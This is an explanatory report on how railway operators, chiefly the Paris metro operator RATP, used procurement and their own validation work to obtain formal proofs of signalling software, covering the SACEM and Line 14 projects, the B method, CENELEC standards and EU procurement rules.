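# How railway operators used procurement to demand formal proof of signalling software

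## What railway operators buy and what a formal proof establishes

Railway signalling systems control where trains may go and how fast they may travel. They relied on levers and then electrical relays for more than a century, but since the late 1970s computers have increasingly taken over. An error in a signalling program can therefore put two trains on the same stretch of track. Some buyers have responded by demanding a formal proof of the software. This is a mathematical demonstration, checked by a software tool, that a program satisfies a stated property in every case the proof's assumptions allow. The best-known of these buyers is RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro. Its experience may be a model for organisations that want evidence that the AI systems they buy are safe.

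### The equipment and the accidents it prevents

An interlocking is the equipment that prevents anyone from setting conflicting routes or moving points (the movable rails at a junction) under a train. When a signaller or a control computer requests a route, the interlocking checks that no conflicting route is open, moves the points, locks them, and only then shows the driver a signal to proceed. It releases the track for other trains once the train has passed. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) explains that suppliers usually write one generic program and adapt it to each site with configuration data, such as a table of the routes that conflict and the point positions each one needs. Even if the program is sound, an error in that table can make it dangerous at a particular station.

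Automatic train protection (ATP) is the safety function that limits a train's speed and movement and brakes the train if it passes a limit. It protects against a driver passing a red signal or taking a curve too fast, which an interlocking does not do. Equipment on board receives the speed limits ahead and a movement authority, the point up to which the train may run. From these it calculates a braking curve, the highest speed at each position from which the train can still stop in time. If the train exceeds that speed, the equipment applies the brakes.

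Communications-based train control (CBTC) is a metro control system in which trains and trackside computers exchange positions and movement limits by radio. Older systems divide the line into fixed sections and treat a whole section as occupied when any part of a train is in it. In CBTC, a trackside computer called the zone controller uses the position of each train instead, so trains can run closer together. Operators buy it for the extra capacity. But more of the safety depends on software, which has to estimate where every train is and how far off each estimate might be.

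Signalling is meant to prevent a few kinds of accident. Trains collide because two of them were authorised to use the same track. They derail because points moved or were unlocked beneath them, or because they were going too fast. A safety property is a precise statement of a dangerous condition that must never occur, such as two conflicting routes being open at the same time.

### Who does what in a purchase

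The operator runs the railway or its infrastructure and buys the signalling, which the supplier designs and sells. An independent assessor judges whether the software meets its requirements and suits its purpose, and a national safety authority authorises the system to run. Acceptance is a separate, formal decision by the operator that the delivered system meets the contract and may enter service.

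European standards settle some of this but leave a surprising amount undecided. The two most relevant standards here are published by CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023) contains EN 50716, the standard for railway software, which succeeds EN 50128. Its *Railway Application* (2026) contains the new edition of EN 50129, which covers the evidence that signalling electronics need for safety acceptance. Public procurement in Europe refers to EN 50129.

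Under EN 50716, every project at one of the four safety integrity levels, which rise with the risk a failure would bring, must have an assessor. Either the supplier or the customer may appoint the assessor, who may work for either of them if organisationally independent of the people who specify, write, test and validate the software. EN 50129 is even less strict, because it specifies what evidence must be presented but mostly leaves open who must produce it. The European rules therefore allow an operator to do safety analysis in its own engineering department but do not require it.

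### Testing a program and proving something about it

Testing a program means running it under controlled conditions and comparing its behaviour with the specification. Suppose a controller has 100 yes/no variables, such as whether a route is open or a section is occupied. These variables can have up to 2^100 combinations of values, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A test rig that checked a billion combinations per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Many of the combinations can never arise in service, and good testers choose cases at limits and boundaries, where errors tend to occur, but their tests still cover only a tiny sample.

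A proof covers the combinations without visiting them one by one. An invented example shows how. Routes A and B cross each other, and the program recalculates both in every cycle by two rules:

- Route A is open in the next cycle if there is a request for A and route B is closed now.
- Route B is open in the next cycle if there is a request for B and route A is closed now.

The safety property is that routes A and B are never open together. The program violates it when both requests arrive in the same cycle while both routes are closed, because both conditions then hold and both routes open. A tester who opens one route and then requests the other will miss this fault, because the second route stays closed.

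A tool can prove the property by checking that it holds when the program starts and that no single cycle leads from a state where it holds to one where it fails. If both checks succeed, the property holds after any number of cycles, by mathematical induction. In the example, the second check fails, and the tool returns the failing case, called a counterexample. The programmer can then add a condition that B stays closed whenever A is about to open. With this condition, the check succeeds whatever values the controller's other variables take, because the bad outcome would contradict the two rules together.

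Real proofs are harder than this. A tool may return a counterexample that starts from a state the program can never reach, and engineers then have to prove a further property to exclude that state. Model checkers, which explore the states of a finite model automatically, run out of memory or time when the model is too big. Theorem provers can handle larger or even infinite models but need more human guidance. EN 50716 notes that because real systems are so complex, complete analysis of this sort is rare in practice, except for the critical components of safety-critical systems. Interlockings and ATP are such components.

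Errors that last one cycle, as in the example of the simultaneous request, do occur in practice. Pete Duggan, chief engineer at Siemens Rail Automation, wrote in the trade magazine Rail Engineer that proof tools had found safety requirements that failed for individual cycles, and that conventional testing would have had great trouble finding these failures.

### What a proof depends on

Every formal proof depends on which properties people chose to prove, what they assumed about the world outside the program, and which tools they used.

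The properties to be proved can be incomplete. In the example of the two crossing routes, the corrected program never has both open, and the proof of that is valid. But if the request for A lapses while a train is still on the crossing, route A closes, route B opens, and a second train can run into the first. The proof did not rule this out because nobody had specified that a route must stay locked until its train has cleared it.

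Writing down the requirements turned out to be a large part of the work. When Siemens's British signalling business, then called Invensys Rail, first tried formal proof on an interlocking in 2001, experienced engineers knew the signalling principles but had mostly not written them down. Requirements that everyone had thought clear were imprecise. Partly for that reason, and partly because of the tools, the company judged the approach unfit for commercial use. Years later, on a metro contract abroad, its engineers started from safety requirements that two successful projects had used. Some were still ambiguous or contradicted each other, as Duggan reported in Rail Engineer. Human testers who knew the principles had been filling the gaps without noticing, which a proof tool cannot do.

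An environment assumption is a statement about trains, staff or other equipment that a proof takes as given. A proof about a zone controller might assume that trains report their position within a certain error, or that their brakes achieve at least a certain deceleration on wet rail. Ter Beek and colleagues warn that if an assumption is wrong or incomplete, the system can malfunction even though its software is provably correct. The operator maintains the track and writes the rules that staff follow, so it has much of the knowledge needed to get these assumptions right, and a supplier would have to ask for some of it or guess.

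*25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) describes the chain of tools RATP uses to check software after a supplier has written it. A translator turns the software into a formal model, a proof engine tests the model against the safety requirements and the environment assumptions, and an analyser interprets any counterexample. If the translator were faulty, the engine would have proved something about a different program. EN 50716 addresses tool faults by putting tools into classes. It separates proof engines from code generators because a faulty proof engine can leave an existing error undetected, while a faulty code generator can put a new error into the software that runs on the train.

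EN 50716 recommends proof, but CENELEC concedes in the standard's introduction that nobody yet knows how to prove safety-related software of any real complexity free of faults, above all faults in its specification and design. The two are consistent because a proof establishes only that particular bad things cannot happen under particular assumptions. Whether the list of bad things is complete is a matter of judgement, and the buyer has as much at stake in that judgement as anyone.

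### SIL 4

Interlockings and ATP normally have to meet SIL 4, the highest of the four safety integrity levels. CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2018), the previous edition of EN 50129, relates each level to a tolerable rate of unsafe failure. For SIL 4 the rate is between 10^-9 and 10^-8 per hour for each function. At the higher rate, a function fails unsafely on average once in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. A network with a thousand such functions could therefore have an unsafe failure roughly every eleven years.

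*Railway applications*, an older guide that has since been withdrawn, described how a supplier works out such targets. The supplier analyses what could cause each hazard, divides the tolerable hazard rate among the functions involved, looks up the SIL for each function, and then derives failure rates for the equipment.

Engineers can estimate those rates for hardware from how components wear out and break. Software does not wear out. It fails when particular inputs trigger an error that has been there since someone made it. Running a program for 11,400 years to measure its failure rate is also impossible. The standards therefore assign a set of working methods to each level, and a supplier justifies a SIL 4 rating for its software by showing that it followed the methods for that level. The claim that these methods achieve the stated rate initially rested on the opinion of the experts who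 drafted the standards.

### What the standards require at SIL 3 and 4

EN 50128 came into force in 2001 and gave formal methods its "highly recommended" rating at SIL 3 and 4. Accounts differ on how much force that had. ter Beek and colleagues describe formal methods as "mandatory" under the standard. Bonvoisin, who headed the RATP division responsible for reliability and safety, wrote that it did not forbid processes that relied entirely on tests, and that some of RATP's suppliers used semi-formal methods, which involve no proof. His reading fits the text of the successor better. National bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw standards that conflict with EN 50716, so the newer text is now the one that counts for new developments. It ranks the main techniques for checking software components as follows:

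| Technique | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Static analysis (examining code without running it) | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Dynamic analysis and testing | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Measuring how much of the code the tests cover | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

"Highly recommended" means that a developer who leaves a technique out must record why and justify the alternative, unless they use a combination of techniques that the standard has already approved. At SIL 3 and 4, the standard approves two combinations for this stage: formal proof with testing and coverage measurement, or static analysis with testing and coverage measurement. Formal proof is again highly recommended for configuration data at these levels, but neither of the combinations approved for that data includes it. The standard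 also lists formal methods among its modelling techniques and highly recommends them from SIL 1 upwards. However, a supplier need choose only one modelling technique with that rating, and state diagrams or data flow diagrams are enough.

When a supplier uses an approved combination, EN 50716 obliges the assessor to accept the choice and check only that the supplier applied it correctly. An assessor who wants a proof therefore has no basis in the standard for insisting on one. No change to this is under way. *Railway Applications* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body EVS about a draft amendment, describes clarifications on artificial intelligence and machine learning that leave the technical requirements as they are.

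IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of programmable electronics, also recommends formal methods at SIL 4 without requiring them. According to *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020), major European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to make the standard require them. The same history reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence, as a customer, drafted a procurement standard that required suppliers to specify and verify safety-critical software formally. Several defence companies tried to have it withdrawn, but the ministry issued it as an interim standard in 1991 and kept the requirement in the full version of 1997. A later issue recommended civil standards instead.

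A railway operator is in a similar position to that ministry. If it asks only for conformity with EN 50716 at SIL 4, a supplier can deliver software without formally proving anything about it, and the assessor will have to accept the method. If the operator wants proof, it has to require it in the contract or do the proof itself. Duggan, in Rail Engineer, named four bodies whose contracts already required formal proof before new signalling entered service: RATP, New York City Transit, the Stockholm metro and Trafikverket, which manages Sweden's national rail network.

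## Imposing a proof method on a supplier: RATP from SACEM to Line 14

RATP began to demand formal proof after trouble with SACEM, the first French railway system in which software had a safety-critical role. RATP and SNCF, the national railway, ordered SACEM for line A of the RER, the regional express network that crosses Paris. Line A was the most crowded in the city. Its drivers followed trackside signals, and trains ran 2 minutes 30 seconds apart. Computerised ATP would let them run every two minutes. That raised capacity by a quarter, to 60,000 passengers an hour, and spared the operators the cost of building another line.

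Three French companies developed the system, with GEC Alsthom (now Alstom) in the lead and Matra Transport (later part of Siemens) as a partner. They worried that a computer might miscalculate, so they invented the coded processor, which Dolle (2007) describes in *Le CBTC*. Every safety-critical variable carries an arithmetic code. At the end of each cycle, a separate device compares the codes with their expected values and, if they differ, sets all outputs to their safe state. The companies also worried that the program itself might be wrong. The coded processor cannot detect such errors, because a computer that correctly executes a faulty program still produces the right codes.

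### The first proof and the second

Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, interviewed engineers from GEC Alsthom and RATP in April 1992, three years after SACEM reached full capacity. Pierre Chapront, a technical director at GEC Alsthom, told them he had made the original decision to use proof. He wanted to test the new software exhaustively but knew this was impossible, so around 1980 he started reading the research literature, where he found the method of the British computer scientist Tony Hoare.

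For each procedure (a small named part of a program), an engineer using Hoare's method writes a precondition, which must be true when the procedure starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it ends. For a procedure that picks the lower of two speed limits, the postcondition might be that the result equals one of the limits and exceeds neither. The engineer then proves that if the precondition is true, running the code always makes the postcondition true. GEC Alsthom's team did this for 111 procedures on the train and 21 beside the track, largely by hand. They found the work very cumbersome, but it revealed bugs, some of them safety-critical.

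But the method had a weakness. The people who wrote the conditions could see the code, and RATP was concerned that they might copy its logic into the conditions that were supposed to check it. If a procedure released the brake too early and its postcondition allowed that, the proof would still succeed. By then there were also three separately proved sets of software, and nobody knew whether they were consistent with each other.

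RATP therefore wanted to "validate the validation", as Craigen and colleagues put it. A team of ten, including people from RATP and SNCF, wrote a new mathematical specification after the fact. They worked down from what the system was supposed to do towards the code, while others worked up from the procedures, and they compared the results where the two met. They had no software tool for this work. The experts included Jean-Raymond Abrial, a French computer scientist who was then developing the B method.

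Bonvoisin gives a more alarming reason for the extra work, which is that tests on the line had revealed unsafe behaviour after validation was over. This does not come up in the 1992 interviews, but the two reasons are compatible, and such behaviour would have given RATP good reason to distrust the earlier checks.

Accounts of what the second proof uncovered do not quite agree:

- Craigen and colleagues, the earliest source, counted 15 to 20 "differences".
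- Pelhate (2001), in *B : Une méthode de développement de logiciels sûrs*, a set of RATP slides, gave about 20 errors of design or coding.
- Dmitrieva (2014), in *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP*, counted 10 unsafe bugs that the test-based process had missed.
- Bonvoisin, in slides from 2016, gave about 20 unsafe scenarios.

The simplest reading is that the team found about 20 discrepancies, around half of them dangerous, although Bonvoisin's wording does not fit this. All the figures come from people at RATP or the supplier, and none of these accounts describes an individual bug. Even the lowest count is ten dangerous faults in software that had already passed its tests.

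According to Pelhate, the discovery of the errors delayed the start of service by a year. Formal methods accounted for some 120,000 of the project's 315,000 person-hours. Proof and respecification together made up 54% of the validation effort, and the supplier saved nothing on testing. GEC Alsthom concluded that specifying and proving software while writing it would be more efficient than doing so afterwards.

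### Who asked for the second proof

Whether SACEM counts as a case of a buyer demanding proof depends on who made the demand, and accounts differ. Dehbonei and Mejia (1994), in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*, credit "the certification authorities" with asking for the extra validation. Both worked for GEC Alsthom, and Mejia, who managed its formal methods work, took part in the 1992 interviews. Dolle, writing for Siemens, credits RATP with the demand.

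These statements conflict less than they seem to. In the 1980s RATP was both the customer and the body responsible for certifying the safety of its trains and their onboard systems. For SACEM it took part in a special committee of ten, which included academic experts and members from RATP, SNCF and the civil aviation authority. A supplier's engineer could naturally call the committee's members certification authorities, even though some worked for the buyers. The evidence does not show whether RATP's own staff or one of the outsiders first proposed the second proof. But RATP wanted it, helped carry it out, and could have refused to let the trains run without it.

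SACEM is therefore only partly a case of an operator imposing proof on a supplier. The supplier chose to use proof, and the people at RATP were initially sceptical. They then demanded a second, more independent proof, and they had a certifier's power as well as a customer's, whereas an ordinary buyer would have had only the contract.

### Paying for a tool and naming the method

GEC Alsthom went on to use B before RATP required it. By the end of 1991 its engineers had specified and proved an entire ATP program for the Calcutta metro in B. They also used B on a speed-control system for SNCF, partly because the company regarded formal methods as a safety argument in export markets, but they gave up part of the SNCF proof to meet deadlines. Dehbonei and Mejia concluded from SACEM that industrial use of B was unthinkable without proper tools. There were none to buy, so GEC Alsthom had built its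 own.

RATP wanted B for its next big project, the driverless metro line Météor (now Line 14), but the best available tools were one supplier's in-house software. In 1993 RATP began to fund their conversion into a commercial product, Atelier B. SNCF and INRETS, the French transport research institute, also took part, and *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software* (Valancogne, 2012) credits the investments of all three with bringing B into industry. Steria, a software company, developed the product. According to the timeline in *Atelier B, from Steria to Clearsy* (2025), the first version came out in 1994 and the industrial version in 1998. Because Steria was not a signalling supplier, Matra Transport could use a tool that had originated at GEC Alsthom.

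RATP spent several million euros on this, according to Lecomte's *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2009). Lecomte, who works for ClearSy, the company founded in 2001 to continue the work on B, describes the original funding as "a one-man decision". RATP's commitment to proof at first depended on one person who was willing to pay for a prototype, though in hindsight it may look like settled policy.

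Atelier B was not itself developed using formal methods, so its prover had to be checked in other ways. Outside experts reviewed it, and engineers built a second prover on a different principle to check most of the mathematical rules the first one used. A committee proved the remaining rules by hand. The engineers then wrote a third, very small prover to check the second. Lecomte writes that at one point RATP had about as many people verifying the development process and its documents as the supplier had engineers producing the software.

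By Bonvoisin's account, RATP imposed B on Matra Transport for Météor's ATP in 1995. This time, both sides agree that the demand came from RATP. Dmitrieva, also of RATP, wrote that the operator "forces its supplier" to use the method, and Dolle, from the supplier's side, wrote that RATP required formal methods. Two years before the date Bonvoisin gives, RATP had already begun funding the tools needed to make its demand feasible, with Météor in mind.

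### How B works, on a small example

In the B method, engineers write a mathematical specification, turn it into a program by stages, and prove at each stage that the result still meets the specification. Dolle illustrates the method with a one-line requirement that a train in a forbidden zone must apply its emergency brake. The version below is shorter than his but includes some steps he omits.

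The engineers first write an abstract specification. It treats the train's position as the set of points on the line that the train covers, and the zone as another set of points. The brake is either TRUE (applied) or FALSE. They then state an invariant, a property that must hold in every state of the system:

position ∩ zone ≠ ∅ ⇔ brake = TRUE

The brake is on exactly when the train and the zone share at least one point. The specification also contains an operation that runs in every cycle. It receives the train's new position p, stores it, and sets the brake to TRUE if p overlaps the zone and to FALSE otherwise.

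From this text the tool generates a proof obligation, a statement that a person or a program must prove before the work counts as correct. Here the statement is that if the invariant holds before the operation, it also holds afterwards. This is easy to prove because the operation sets the brake by the same rule the invariant states. If the engineer had forgotten to update the brake, the statement would be that the *new* position overlaps the zone exactly when the *old* brake value is TRUE. Nothing guarantees that, so the proof would fail.

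Next comes refinement, in which the engineers replace mathematical objects with things a computer can store. The train becomes two whole numbers, a for its rear and b for its front, and the zone becomes c and d. A linking statement records that the position is every whole number from a to b, and the zone every whole number from c to d. The overlap test becomes a series of comparisons:

```
IF    c > d   THEN brake := FALSE   (the zone is empty)
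ELSIF b <= c  THEN brake := FALSE   (the train is short of the zone)
ELSIF a > d   THEN brake := FALSE   (the train is past the zone)
ELSE               brake := TRUE
```

For each branch, one must prove that the brake value agrees with the abstract specification under that branch's condition. Dolle's longer program has seven branches and eight such proof obligations, the last for the case in which no branch applies. He leaves the proof for the second branch as an exercise for the reader, but it is impossible. Suppose the train covers metres 80 to 100 and the zone runs from metre 100 to metre 150. Then b equals c and the program releases the brake, even though the train and the zone share the point at metre 100. Proof obligations expose this kind of error, whether Dolle included it deliberately or by mistake.

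Writing b < c instead fixes this. Every point of the train then lies before every point of the zone, so the obligation holds. The last branch is now correct too. When the program reaches it, the zone is not empty, the front of the train is at or beyond c, and its rear is at or before d. The larger of a and c therefore lies in both the train and the zone, so they overlap and the brake must be on.

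Once the engineers have proved every refinement, a tool translates the final version into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical work. The translation is simple because the last stage of B allows only basic constructions. GEC Alsthom's version, for instance, excluded floating-point numbers and memory allocation while the program runs. Siemens later used two independently built translators to guard against an error in either.

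Someone still has to judge whether the invariant means the same as the original sentence about trains and forbidden zones. This is hard in real projects because, as Lecomte points out, a requirement of two or three lines can become a full page of mathematics. B also cannot express timing directly, so engineers can reason about time only by assuming that the program runs at fixed intervals, which the hardware must guarantee.

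### The size of the Météor proof

Line 14 opened on 15 October 1998 with seven stations on 7.2 kilometres of track. Its 19 driverless trains could run 85 seconds apart, and the system also had to handle manually driven trains on the same line. One kind of computer managed the whole line, another managed each section of track, and a third was installed on each train. The safety-critical software in all three was developed using the B method.

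The standard figures for the project go back to Behm, Benoit and colleagues (1999), in *Météor*, and many later writers repeat them:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 |
| Lines of Ada generated from B | 86,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 |
| Share that needed manual proof | 8.1% |

The tool proved nearly 92% of the 27,800 obligations automatically. People had to work on the remaining 2,250 or so, and in the end every obligation was proved.

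Bonvoisin's slides of 2016 give a much larger figure of 150,000 lines of Ada generated from B. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) also gives 150,000 lines, but as the total for the generated code and the data, which describe the particular line, such as the track layout, the position of the points and the length of the trains. This total is consistent with the smaller figure if about 64,000 lines were data, in which case the slides were wrong to describe the whole as generated from B. The distinction matters because the B proofs covered the code but assumed certain properties of the data, and someone had to check separately that the real data had those properties.

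Pelhate reported that software developed in B cost about as much as software developed and validated conventionally, and was of higher quality. The costs were similar partly because the proof replaced Matra's tests of each small unit of the program. The comparison looks less favourable to the buyer once the millions that RATP spent on Atelier B and the staff who checked it are included, but RATP had to pay for the tool only once, and later projects could also use it.

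### What RATP still checked itself

RATP's policy was to validate safety software a second time, independently of the supplier and by different methods, so it did not take Matra's proof as sufficient. In 1990, the year after SACEM reached full capacity, it had set up its own laboratory for assessing safety software.

For Météor, the engineers began with the specifications Matra had used. They criticised each function and listed the safety properties it should have, for example that no train's permitted stopping point may lie beyond another train. They then built their own model of each function, in a language that describes a system as a set of interacting state machines, and used it to design tests and check the results. They ran the tests on the real equipment, connected to a simulator of the trains and track. In all, they wrote 23 models and ran more than 5,000 tests.

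Boulanger and Gallardo report that RATP's engineers on Météor made 400 criticisms of the specifications on safety grounds and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions in three applications. A proof in B assumes that the specification is correct, which explains the 400 criticisms. The 110 anomalies are harder to interpret. Some may have come from early versions with unfinished proofs, and some may have been faithful implementations of a bad specification. Boulanger and Gallardo do not break them down, but they state that Matra's final release contained none of the safety-critical ones.

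Matra had a tool that converted a description of the line into data for each computer. To check the data, RATP built a tool that converted them back into a description, and compared the result with the original. This comparison alone revealed "a great many errors". The engineers also expressed safety properties of the data in a mathematical language and used a tool to check them case by case. Some violations were real problems, while others came from track layouts that nobody had planned for but that turned out to be acceptable.

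Even when RATP could dictate the supplier's method, it kept a laboratory that could find faults in the result. A buyer who copied the contract clause but had no such laboratory would have missed the 400 criticisms, and possibly the 110 anomalies.

### Has the software really never needed a correction?

The best-known claim about Météor is that its proved software has worked without correction since the line opened. Several people have made it, in slightly different forms:

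| Who | Affiliation | Year | What they claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecomte | ClearSy, which makes Atelier B | 2007, again in 2009 | Still version 1.0; no bug detected after the proofs, in testing or in service |
| Dolle | Siemens, which had taken over Matra Transport | 2007 | No anomaly in any software developed this way since Météor opened |
| Dmitrieva | RATP | 2014 | No further release needed after commissioning |
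| Bonvoisin | RATP | 2016 | No modification ever needed since the start of service |

Everyone who wrote these accounts worked for the operator, the supplier or the maker of the tool. They were well placed to know, and their accounts, which span 18 years, agree on the main point. But none of the accounts includes a fault log or an outside audit, so the claim rests on the writers' word.

RATP probably never had to replace the safety-critical program on Line 14 between 1998 and 2016. *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Lecomte, 2007) first made the claim in a broader form, reporting that nobody detected any bugs after the proofs, even during functional validation. That goes too far. It is hard to reconcile with the 110 anomalies that RATP's own engineers found, unless every one of them predates the proofs or does not count as a bug. Claude Hennebert, a senior RATP official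 in 1998, was more careful when he called the software "almost perfect" (*quasi parfait*) at the first attempt.

The claim is also narrower than it may seem. It covers the generated program but not the data, which have to change whenever the track does. RATP was already extending the line in 2000, and it could use the same program on the longer line because the code was separate from the data. The claim also excludes the rest of the software, such as the parts with no safety role. And it depends on what counts as a fault. Lecomte himself mentions a metro whose automatic pilot could not stop a train at a platform because of an error in the specification. The program did what the specification required, so by a strict definition it had no bug, but passengers on the platform would have considered this a fault.

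Eighteen years without a dangerous failure is weak evidence for the failure rates that SIL 4 demands. Even if all 19 of the original trains had run day and night for the whole period, they would have accumulated only about 3 million train-hours. If dangerous failures occurred at random at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours would be e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. A clean record over 3 million hours therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one per million hours. The upper limit for SIL 4 is a hundred times lower, so confidence in the software has to come mainly from the proofs and the checks around them.

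The record also does not show that B caused the success. SACEM's suppliers wrote its software conventionally, and its experts proved parts of it afterwards. Yet Bonvoisin reports that RATP had detected no unsafe behaviour in SACEM after 26 years of operation, a longer clean record than Météor's. If both reports are right, the two systems ended up about equally safe, as far as anyone can tell from service, and B's advantage was in finding the errors earlier and avoiding SACEM's year of delay.

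A fair comparison would set Météor against driverless systems of similar size whose suppliers used no proof. It would count faults by one definition, include those found before opening, and adjust for hours of service. It would also allow for RATP's 5,000 tests, because a buyer that checks so thoroughly might have obtained a clean record from conventionally written software too. Nobody who made the claim offered such a comparison.

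### Suppliers keep the method

The effect on the suppliers is easier to establish. According to Pelhate, Matra Transport was using B on all its projects by 2001, even for parts with no safety role. For the Canarsie line in New York, where the new system opened in 2006, its successor at Siemens wrote nearly 270,000 lines of B and proved more than 80,000 proof obligations. A tool derived three quarters of the detailed model from the abstract one, which engineers had done by hand for Météor. By 2009 Siemens and Alstom, which Lecomte estimated together held about 80% of the world metro market, both claimed to develop most of their safety-critical software in B.

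RATP had paid for much of the groundwork, and metros elsewhere benefited from it. Alstom had started using B on its own initiative, while Matra adopted it because RATP insisted and kept using it after the requirement ended. At the start of the 2000s, they were the only signalling suppliers using B, and European competition rules no longer allowed RATP to specify a method that would have excluded all the others.

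## Writing a proof requirement that competition law allows

Public buyers in the European Union may not write specifications that favour particular firms without good reason. For railways and other utilities, the current rules are in *Directive 2014/25/EU* (2014), which replaced a directive of March 2004. RATP first had to stop naming B at about the start of the 2000s, so an even earlier text probably applied then. None of RATP's accounts identifies the article concerned, but the 2014 rules fit what they describe.

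### What the directive allows

Article 60 deals with technical specifications, the part of the tender documents that describes what the buyer wants. A specification may refer to a particular method of production if the method is linked to the subject of the contract and proportionate to the contract's value and aims. On that basis alone, a demand for proof of SIL 4 software looks easy to defend.

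The same article also requires a specification to give bidders equal access and not to create unjustified obstacles to competition. A specification may not name a make, a source or a process characteristic of one firm's products if this favours or eliminates certain bidders. The EU Court of Justice has ruled on the same ban in a separate directive for ordinary public authorities. *EU court clarifies technical specification rules*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, lists two exceptions. A buyer may include such a reference when the subject of the contract justifies it, or when the buyer has no other way to describe what it wants precisely and intelligibly. In the second case, the buyer must add the words "or equivalent".

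A tender that named B would have eliminated every bidder except Alstom and Siemens. A lawyer could have argued that B did not characterise any one firm's products, because the company that sold Atelier B made no signalling. RATP could also have argued that passenger safety justified the restriction, but a rival would then have pointed to EN 50128, which let suppliers reach SIL 4 with tests alone.

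Adding "or equivalent" might not have solved this, because the exception for things that are hard to describe precisely does not seem to apply. A buyer can ask for a demonstration that certain dangerous states cannot occur whatever the inputs, which is what it wants from B, without naming B.

### RATP's clause and what became of it

RATP nevertheless wrote a clause of this kind. Bidders had to show that they had reached the required safety level either with B or with another method of "equivalent proving capacity", and the bidder had to demonstrate the equivalence. Members of RATP's staff have given three accounts of the period:

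- In 2014, Dmitrieva explained that procurement law forbade RATP to favour a supplier, that forcing bidders to use formal methods would do so, and that RATP was therefore "only allowed to encourage" proof. This account does not mention the clause.
- In 2016, Bonvoisin quoted the clause as the one RATP used once it could no longer insist on B, and did not mention that RATP ever withdrew it.
- Blanc and Ordioni (2019), in *HLL Tutorial by RATP*, quoted the same words and added that the clause "had to be removed" because of the competition rules.

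Only the latest account mentions that RATP removed the clause, but the removal explains the other two. After Météor, RATP switched to the clause in the early 2000s, dropped it before 2014, and could then only encourage proof. None of the three accounts dates the removal or mentions a complaint or a court ruling. RATP may have lost an argument with a bidder, or its lawyers may have been cautious.

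Whatever the law required, the clause was flawed because nobody had defined "proving capacity". Proof in B shows that code agrees with a whole specification, while a tool that checks finished software proves only the properties that someone has listed. Whether the two are equivalent therefore depends on which properties are listed. The bidder also had to demonstrate equivalence in its bid, before the software existed, so it could only show what its method had achieved on an earlier product.

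The words about the required safety level are a subtler weakness. If a buyer states a performance requirement, the directive forbids it to reject a bid that complies with a European standard covering that requirement. A supplier that relied on tests could argue that it followed EN 50128, which leads to SIL 4, and that its method was therefore as good as B for RATP's stated purpose. The argument fails if the buyer asks for a demonstration that a property holds in every reachable state, because no standard treats a finite set of tests as showing that.

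Some suppliers chose semi-formal methods such as SCADE (a graphical language from which a tool generates code) or Petri nets (diagrams of how a system moves between states). On a strict reading of the clause, these suppliers should not have qualified without adding a proof. RATP eventually solved this by specifying a set of proof tools that worked on such software and providing it to two of the suppliers, Ansaldo and Thales.

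RATP's caution was more reasonable in 2000 than it would be now, because a requirement is harder to justify when fewer suppliers can meet it. Bonvoisin recalls that people with the right skills were hard to find until the middle of the 2000s. By 2016 universities taught formal methods widely, and a supplier without its own experts could hire one of several specialist companies. A demand for proof by any method would now exclude far fewer bidders than a demand for B did in 2000. The directive lets a buyer consult the market before issuing a tender, so an operator can find out how many suppliers could comply and keep the answers as evidence that its requirement is proportionate.

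### Do Swedish buyers mandate proof?

In Rail Engineer, Duggan of Siemens listed Trafikverket and the Stockholm metro among the buyers that require proof by contract. Both are subject to the same directive as RATP, which suggests that Dmitrieva's reading of the law, under which no operator in the EU could require this, is not the only possible one. Duggan also listed New York City Transit, which the directive does not cover. The trade site Railway Technology has a similar list, which includes the Swedish and Norwegian national railways.

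Neither article quotes a contract. Both lists include the Paris metro, whose staff say they have no such power. Duggan may have counted any operator that obtains a proof before commissioning, whoever carries it out. Siemens was also in partnership with Prover Technology, the Swedish company whose proof tools the article recommends.

Under the Swedish Transport Agency's *Requirements on track side Control Command and Signalling system*, applicants must demonstrate safety using EN 50128 and its companion standards and have an independent assessor review the result. Those standards leave formal proof optional, so any obligation to provide it probably comes from the buyer rather than from Swedish regulation.

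Trafikverket's public documents concern Cst, an older type of relay interlocking at Stockholm Central and nearby. *Formell verifiering av CST ställverk* (Larsson, Beylin and Helander, 2010) describes how Prover Technology verified several of these for a client. Software read the circuit drawings and turned each relay into a logical formula, for example that a coil has current in the next step if a certain combination of contacts is closed now. Engineers wrote the safety requirements in the same language, working from signalling plans and tables of conflicting routes, and ran a proof tool on the result.

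The client had a large say in what the proof covered. The tender documents set the scope, and the client and Prover Technology settled the details together. In earlier projects they had agreed to treat the relays operated from the control system as fixed in one position. The client also chose which hardware faults to consider. The model included coils that fail to receive current, one fault at a time. It left out contacts that stick, which Larsson and colleagues call more dangerous but rarer.

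Trafikverket also publishes a guideline for drawing new Cst circuits, *Riktlinjer för projektering av Cst signalställverk i Microstation* (Olsson, 2018). Designers must use Trafikverket's library of standard symbols, and Prover Extractor, a commercial program, must be able to read the drawing without errors. The program must be able to read every circuit in full if the interlocking is going to be formally verified. The guideline does not require designers to prove anything, but it names one company's product. The directive would normally discourage this in a tender, although the need to match existing drawings might justify it.

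More recently, Trafikverket supplied real infrastructure data for *ERTMS L3 trackside with moving block Formalization* (Europe's Rail, 2026), which describes a demonstrator that combines tests with formal verification of selected properties. Because this was research, it shows little about what Trafikverket puts in its contracts.

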